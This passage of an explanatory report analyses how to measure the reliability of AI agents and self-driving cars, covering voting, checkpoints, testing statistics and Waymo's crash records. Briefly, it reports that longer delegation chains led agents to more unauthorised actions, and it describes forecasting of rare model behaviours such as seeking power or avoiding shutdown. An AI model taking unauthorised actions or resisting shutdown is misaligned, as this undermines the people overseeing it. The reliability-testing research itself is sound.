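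The formula also assumes that errors are independent from one reply to the next, and they mostly were. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. One needed 18 rounds of voting, which would be practically impossible if its error rate were one in 1,000. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

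If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. A single move like this would have ruined the run. Voting could easily fail on the piece-swapping puzzle of Pushkin and Abbé, where models usually got a few moves wrong. The difficult moves tended to differ between models, so combining votes from different models is worth trying.

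Tower of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, a short line of text contains everything the next call needs, and each move has one right answer that a program can compare exactly. Nothing irreversible happens before the vote. An agent that pays suppliers could use voting to read an account number from an invoice, but counting votes among five differently worded emails to a supplier would be harder. Deciding what to do about an unclear invoice is harder still, because the most popular answer may be wrong.

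Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure, and they largely leave the problem of finding the right steps to future work.

### Checkpoints and missed errors

Voting repeats every step, whereas a checkpoint system saves its progress and repeats only the segments that fail a check. Consider a 1,000-step task in which each step succeeds 99% of the time. An agent that starts again from the beginning after every failed attempt needs

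1/0.99^1000 ≈ 23,000 attempts

on average. If the agent instead works in 20 segments of 50 steps, with a perfect check after each, it needs only 1/0.99^50 ≈ 1.65 attempts per segment. That is about 1,650 steps in total.

Real checks miss some errors. If the check misses 5% of bad segments and never rejects a good one, the share of accepted segments that are correct is

0.605 / (0.605 + 0.395 × 0.05) ≈ 96.8%

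where 0.605 is the chance that a 50-step segment has no errors. All 20 accepted segments are correct only 53% of the time, so the finished work contains an error 47% of the time.

| Segments | Steps run with a perfect check | Finished work has an error, 5% missed | Finished work has an error, 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 steps | 23 million | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 20 of 50 steps | 1,650 | 47% | 12% |
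| 100 of 10 steps | 1,110 | 41% | 10% |
| 1,000 of 1 step | 1,010 | 40% | 10% |

Splitting the task into 20 segments saves a great deal of work, but splitting it further does little to reduce the errors that get through. The agent makes about ten errors in 1,000 steps. If the check misses 5% of them, half an error remains on average, even with a check after every step. Coverage, the share of errors that the system catches and repairs, therefore limits how reliable the finished work can be. With 20 segments, reducing the chance of an error in the finished work to 1% would require a check that misses only about one bad segment in 1,300.

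Few measured checks come close to that. The checker in Dastidar's test of an AI business analyst caught about 20% of failing tasks. If a check caught only 20% of bad segments here, the finished work would be entirely correct about one time in 4,500.

A program can sometimes provide a much better check, for example by confirming that payments add up to the invoice total. For other work, the checker is often another language model, which may share the agent's errors. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Suppose a judge answers incorrectly on half of the questions the agent got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those. It then misses 30% of the agent's errors. At that miss rate per segment, the 20-segment task would end with an error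 97% of the time.

### When repeating the work does not help

The checkpoint calculation also assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent gets one segment wrong every time, and the check independently catches each wrong version 95% of the time. A wrong version will then pass after 20 attempts on average. A limit on attempts would turn this hidden error into a visible failure that a person could handle.

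Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, tested retries on a chain of calculations in which each stage used the result of the one before. They put five kinds of fault into the prompts given to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 30 trials of each. When a tool failed visibly, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it succeeded 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted information, conflicting results from other agents, or acting too early, and retrying only delayed the detection of these three faults.

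The results were similar when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan application, except that recovery from tool faults fell to 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 also recovered from every tool fault in the original version, but from almost none of the three hidden faults.

Retries failed partly because the experiment left the fault in the prompt when the model tried again. Operators can easily make the same mistake. If an agent misreads a bank account number and saves it before a checkpoint, every restart from that checkpoint begins with the wrong number. Chen and colleagues also tested a repair method that seemed to stop errors from spreading, but most of its benefit came from giving the system a state known to be correct, which a real operator would first have to find.

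### Chains of agents

The same study measured how far an error spreads through stages that depend on one another. A hidden error at the first stage corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. The second figure is close to the maximum, which is not very surprising, since a wrong number in a chain of arithmetic normally makes everything after it wrong. Chains of agents that handle documents may recover more often, because a later agent can compare the work with the original.

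Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the reliability of a chain without assuming that its agents succeed or fail independently. They count how often agents succeed together, then calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those counts. In their test, four agents worked on the same 717 missions, and all four succeeded on 53% of them. Using only the results for single agents and pairs, the method gave a lower bound of 25% on that rate, at a 95% confidence level. Adding the results for groups of three raised the bound to 41%.

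All four agents had worked on the same missions, so counting the complete successes would have given a narrower range of about 50–57%. The method is more useful to a company that has tested its agents in pairs and groups of three but never all together.

Chains can also lose information when no agent makes an error. Pan and colleagues warn that a stage with no new information only reprocesses the evidence and may drop important details. Suppose one agent summarises an invoice and leaves out that the supplier's bank details changed last week. A second agent that reviews only the summary can't notice the omission, even if it can correct the arithmetic.

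Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, express this by dividing a planner's chance of failure into two parts:

chance of failure = V + e

V is the lowest chance of failure achievable with the available information, and e is the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce e, but only new information, such as the original records, can reduce V. In tests, access to the records improved the decisions of language agents that already made the best possible use of the reports.

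The content of the reports can matter more than their length. In one model, two providers each have one free time slot, and a coordinator has to find out whether it is the same slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider may report one digit. If both report a first digit of 4, ten shared slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten yes-or-no questions to find out whether the slots match. If one provider reports its first digit and the other its second, only one shared slot is possible, and two questions are always enough. The calculation assumes that every report is accurate, which a language model's summary may not be.

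Pan and colleagues cite Ao and colleagues' result that a single ideal decision-maker with the same information can do at least as well as a chain of decision-makers. Real models are not ideal and often do better with a short, focused prompt, so dividing the work can still help. MAKER handed off its work more than a million times without losing any information, because each handoff included the positions of all the disks.

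Handoffs are harder to keep complete when agents pass on permissions as well as facts. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some systems, even when the agents completed more tasks. They recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation, because the summary that reaches the fifth agent may omit the condition that a manager must approve payments above £5,000.

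## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

An operator who adds voting, checks and narrower permissions still has to show that they worked. If failures have become rare, a test of reasonable length will probably contain none, so the operator needs to know how much a test without failures proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that an agent this bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

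(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Engineers call the result the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 trials |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

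The first row explains why METR would need about 300 tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. This does not mean that an agent that completes 299 trials without a failure has a 95% probability of failing less than once in 100.

Good agents often fail this test too. An agent that fails once in 200 trials on average, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 2,800. A tester can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials from the start, or for two by planning 628. Extending a test after a failure is not equivalent, because it gives a bad agent another chance to pass.

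### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a system at that limit would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the limit is less excessive than it sounds. They asked whether anyone could show that software meets it.

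Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

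Engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures already found and fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

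Testing tends to reveal the most common faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12.

They also calculated what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after a clean run of t₀ hours. The chance of another t hours without a failure is

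t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such as a development method's track record or a mathematical proof, would raise confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a method has produced ten very reliable programs in ten attempts, the same kind of calculation gives the next program an 11 in 12 chance of being very reliable too. A proof applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

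The best-known application of these arguments to a learned system is a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated the driving that would show an autonomous car to be no worse:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles required |
|---|---|
| The death rate is below the human rate, with no deaths in testing | 275 million |
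| The death rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 400 years to cover the second. When the report appeared, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, though fleets have since driven far more. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries.

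These results concern very low failure rates and don't rule out statistical testing altogether, though they are often quoted as if they did. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per task would be good enough for many agents, and 30,000 trials are feasible when an operator can run thousands of copies at once. Checking the answers may cost more than producing them, as Butler and Finelli noted of ordinary software. The larger difficulty is making sure that the trials are valid evidence about the agent in service.

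### Why a clean record proves less for a learned system

The rule of three assumes that test tasks resemble those in service. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 routine tasks with the database agent, which acts on the wrong target in 0.02% of such tasks. There is a 55% chance that the tester will see no wrong-target errors. The rule would then give an upper limit of 0.1% for the error rate, but the rate for the customer who is replacing its servers would be 0.82%. Choosing test tasks to match Dong and colleagues' operational profile would correct for this, but nobody has such a profile for a new agent yet.

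Trials also have to be independent. Suppose an agent passes 300 trials, made up of 30 tasks attempted ten times each. If its failures are pure chance, all 300 count and the limit is about 1%. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, the ten attempts at it count as one trial, and the limit is about 10%. The limit is often somewhere in between, but GPT-5 usually had the same result on every run of a METR task, so repeated attempts can add little. Autonomous driving has the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between a safety monitor's successive decisions as an approximation at best, because one traffic situation can affect many of them.

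Developers also change learned systems frequently. According to Pan and colleagues, test results can become outdated when the operator changes the documents an agent searches, even if the model stays the same. They recommend treating each change that a self-modifying system makes to itself as a repair that requires new tests. Suppose an agent completes 500 tasks a day without a failure, and the count restarts with an update every four weeks. Each version then accumulates 14,000 clean tasks, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 4,700 or higher.

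Fixing a failure does not necessarily make the system safer. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can give confidence that it hasn't. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour may change many others, so this warning applies at least as strongly to learned systems.

Incorrect scoring sets another limit. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. If those errors made a perfect agent fail all 24 tasks, it would score 52%. More generally, a benchmark that marks correct work as wrong on a share w of its tasks can't show a failure rate below w, however many times the agent attempts them.

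Excluding the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved most agents' predictability scores, because agents that were rightly confident no longer looked overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A developer can find many bad answer keys by reviewing only the failures, which are few if the agent is good. But a scoring program that accepts wrong work creates false successes, which a developer can find only by reviewing the successes too.

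Operating records may lack the necessary detail. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions with four errors: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show that two were annoyances and two could have led to a crash. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

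### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers know something about a car before it goes on the road, and taking that knowledge into account can reduce the testing needed. Bayesian inference does this by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then updating those probabilities as results arrive. But an engineer may have good grounds for one broad belief and not for a complete set of probabilities.

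Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. For a clean record, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a car that only just misses the target. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the car meets the target are about

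θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n(p − ε))

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the much lower death rate that the engineers were aiming for, and p is the human death rate. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles. With only 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and have to increase 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock require.

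The 69 million miles only reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. Most of the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the claim is only as good as the evidence for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system, such as one that can bring the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than a neural network. An operator could make a similar argument for a simple program that blocks an agent's dangerous commands. If the operator were already 90% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, about 7,500 trials without a serious failure, instead of 30,000, would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

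The method becomes much stricter once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate that the standard calculation would support after 5 billion. It also never supports a claim stronger than the goal in the original belief, no matter how long the test runs.

Zhao and colleagues extend the calculation to updates. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The extra miles required for the same claim about the new version depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

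| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra failure-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt therefore requires new testing equal to more than a quarter of the original test. In the worst case, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target, and failure-free miles on the old version can't rule this out. Beyond a certain point, a longer failure-free record for the old version increases the testing the new one requires, because it makes this case relatively more likely.

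*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. An assessor may have good reason to think spring and summer are no more dangerous than autumn and winter. It is harder to be 99% sure a new language model is no worse than the old one at every task that matters, especially since some recent models were no more reliable than their predecessors on one of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study.

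### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the tester draws examples from a distribution in which failures are common and gives each one a weight equal to

probability under normal conditions / probability under test conditions

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to harmful replies from language models. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its replies, and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the original model is on average 1,000 times less likely to write those replies. In 500 samples, about 50 are harmful and each counts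 as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model instead, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing only one reply per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

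Importance sampling depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of failure as the original. If it almost never shows one of the original's rare failures, a small sample will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's probabilities. Long agent tasks would be harder still, because each run's weight is a product over every token, so a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Innocent rewording of a request changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

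Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for likely sequences of events that end in failure. It can show engineers what to fix, but the number of failures it finds doesn't measure how often the system fails, because the search seeks out failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for prompts that cause bad behaviour may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place.

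Hardware engineers also speed up tests by making conditions harsher. If a chip ages 50 times as fast in an oven, 1,000 hours there are equivalent to 50,000 hours of normal use, as long as the heat doesn't cause a different kind of failure. For AI, Pan and colleagues propose speeding up tests with heavier use, harder or corrupted inputs, and a harsher environment.

For example, a tester might inject 1,000 tool faults and find that 30 lead to a failed task. If such faults affect one task in 1,000 in service, they will cause about 3 failures per 100,000 tasks. The tester has learned as much about those faults as from a million ordinary tasks, but nothing about failures with other causes.

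Littlewood and Strigini thought stress testing could find bugs but doubted that it could measure reliability for software in general. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, but software fails on particular combinations of events, and its inputs can't be ranked on a single scale of stress. Their objection is weaker for injected faults, because the tester knows what the fault is and can measure how often it occurs. It is much stronger for "difficult prompts", because nobody knows how many ordinary prompts one difficult prompt can replace in a test.

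Running tests faster than real time avoids having to define stress. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing before one failure would be expected at their target failure rate. A system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. An agent's tasks usually take minutes or hours, but an operator can recover some of that time by running copies in parallel.

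### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A model may behave well on 1,000 test requests but fail on some of a billion, because the larger set includes some requests that are unusually likely to trigger unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues try to forecast these failures from the small test. They estimate the probability that each request triggers the behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, and measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

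If the highest probability is 10^(−x), their method assumes that x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, x falls by a third each time:

| Number of requests | x | Highest probability for any one request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
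| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest results from the small test.

The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for this test, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they understate the risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time across all settings, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

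Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast helps a developer decide whether a behaviour will appear once a month or once a century. The main assumption is that requests in service come from the same distribution as those in the test, which would fail if people learned from failed attempts and tried something new. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, so extending the line to billions of requests goes beyond what they tested. Angell and colleagues later combined their sampling method with extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests.

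These studies measured single replies and, for Jones and colleagues, answers to multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Applying the method to an agent would require running each of hundreds of tasks many times to estimate its small probability of failure. The tests would also have to cover failures that appear only after hundreds of steps, which a forecast based on single replies would miss.

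### What current benchmarks can resolve

The rule of three gives the lowest failure rate that a perfect score on a benchmark could rule out with 95% confidence. The answer depends on whether repeated attempts at the same task count as separate trials:

| Benchmark | Tasks × attempts | Limit if only tasks count | Limit if every attempt counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline tasks without known errors | 26 × 5 | 11% | 2.3% |
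| GAIA | 165 × 5 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| METR's suite in early 2026 | 228 × 6 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Business tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues | 507 × 20 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The last column is too optimistic when failures depend on the task, as many do. Both columns also assume that every task is scored correctly and that the benchmark resembles the work in question.

Benchmarks of a few hundred tasks can measure failure rates of 10% or more reasonably well, and the larger ones can at best show that a rate is below about 1%. Showing that the failure rate on new tasks is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. Comparing two agents is harder still when both rarely fail. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 10% and 5%, a tester needs about 430 tasks per agent, and for 1% and 0.5%, about 4,700.

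A purpose-built test with 30,000 varied and correctly scored tasks could show a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Serious failures are usually a small fraction of all failures, so even this may not be enough. The target for the fleet of 100,000 agents was one serious failure in 3.65 billion decisions. Testing that directly would take about 11 billion decisions without a serious failure, which is three years of work for the whole fleet.

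## Field records from self-driving cars

A fleet in everyday service gets far more use than any test provides, and its record is useful if someone counts both the failures and the amount of use. Self-driving cars have the best such record of any learned system, because regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Disengagements in California

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. Companies that test with a safety driver have had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of disengagements, along with each car's monthly mileage. The list includes disengagements where the technology failed or the driver had to take over to stay safe.

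Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly totals from December 2017 to November 2019 as

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where miles driven are the exposure, α sets the company's starting rate per mile and β is its trend. For Cruise, β was −0.072, which means that the rate fell by about 7% a month.

The model assumes at first that the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. To check this, Pan and colleagues squared the gap between the actual and expected count in each month, divided by the expected count, and averaged the results. The average, φ, should be close to 1. It was 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI, whose disengagements came in clusters. Clustered events carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the researchers multiplied each standard error by √φ.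 Converted to yearly changes, their results are:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Yearly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.7 million | 224 | 0.08 | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 1.3 million | 154 | 0.12 | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | +10% | −36% to +89% |

Before the correction, Waymo's trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold for a statistically significant improvement. Afterwards it was only 1.3 below, no longer distinguishable from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

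Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had earlier modelled the same disengagements car by car:

rate for car i on day t = u × λ₀(t) × miles driven that day

Here λ₀(t) is the disengagement rate per mile shared by all the company's cars, and u is a multiplier, averaging 1, that lets the rate vary between cars. The shapes tried for λ₀(t) included curves from software reliability growth models. Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but the starting figure is uncertain because every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

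For Waymo, the two analyses agree fairly well on the size of the improvement and differ mainly on how certain it is.

Hong and colleagues found almost no variation in u at any of the companies. Cars that run the same software should behave alike, but the test was weak because many cars had no disengagements; Cruise's 304 cars had only 154 in total. If the disengagements clustered by month and not by car, the likely causes are changes that affect much of a fleet at once, such as new software or different routes.

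Fenglian Pan, Yinwei Zhang and others (2024) offer an explanation for clustering, which wider error bars only allow for. In their model, an error in one part of a car's perception system temporarily raises the error rate in the others. In a simulator with injected errors, this model fit better than models that treated each part as independent. Fitting such a model to agents in service would require records of which error came first, and nobody has published a long-running set of these.

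### Why a disengagement says little about danger

The number of disengagements depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over often and makes the car look unreliable, while a car that drifts towards a cyclist adds nothing to the count if the driver doesn't react. The number also depends on where the car is tested. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, and the reports don't include enough about driving conditions to show how much of its high rate came from the setting. Cruise also tested in the city and had a much lower rate, so the setting can't easily explain all of Zoox's rate.

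Companies still filed disengagement reports for the more than 9 million test miles that California DMV (2026) announced in February. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). These require companies to report system failures that affect driving instead of disengagements. In its statement of reasons, the DMV cites concern about overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

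The 2017–2019 rates are a good worked example of how to analyse repeated failures, but they are of almost no use for judging today's cars, many of which have no driver to take over.

### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

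| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, because human drivers travel so many miles in these cities that their crash rates have very little sampling error. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

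The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties. Waymo weights the human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, which has a large effect. The weighted human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

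Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles in crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet counts its own cars' miles and every crash they are in, so its rate should be compared with the per-driver figure. If it were compared with the one-in-200 figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look twice as dangerous.

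Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, the latest of which (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles. The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, excludes duplicate reports and trivial incidents, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With 64 crashes, the 68% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 60–76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

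Results varied widely by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers a longer period and a more serious kind of crash.

### Other operators and disputed comparisons

IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox. It could not calculate crash rates because neither company published its driverless miles.

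*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash because mileage data are missing. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the figure is 14, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 45, so there is little evidence about the other companies. The method uses how often cars are hit from behind to estimate exposure. If driverless cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, they will seem better at avoiding other cars than they are.

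Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 52% of driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This reply is strong because airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

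The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so beating it is a modest standard for a new vehicle. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with sober drivers alone because nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. But the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did compare them with newer cars in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so old vehicles explain little of the difference.

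Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits the result to such roads but doesn't make it less valid on them. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

### Whether the miles suffice to judge fatal crashes

Waymo's records do not yet show whether its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant comparison, and it publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed to show that its rate is lower, and one death would leave the result inconclusive.

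If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of that human rate, a record of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing an improvement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the company had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028. However, the national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, and the cars will have run many versions of the software by then. Waymo combines all versions in its figures because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, so the total describes the service's history better than the current software.

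### One flaw in every car

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

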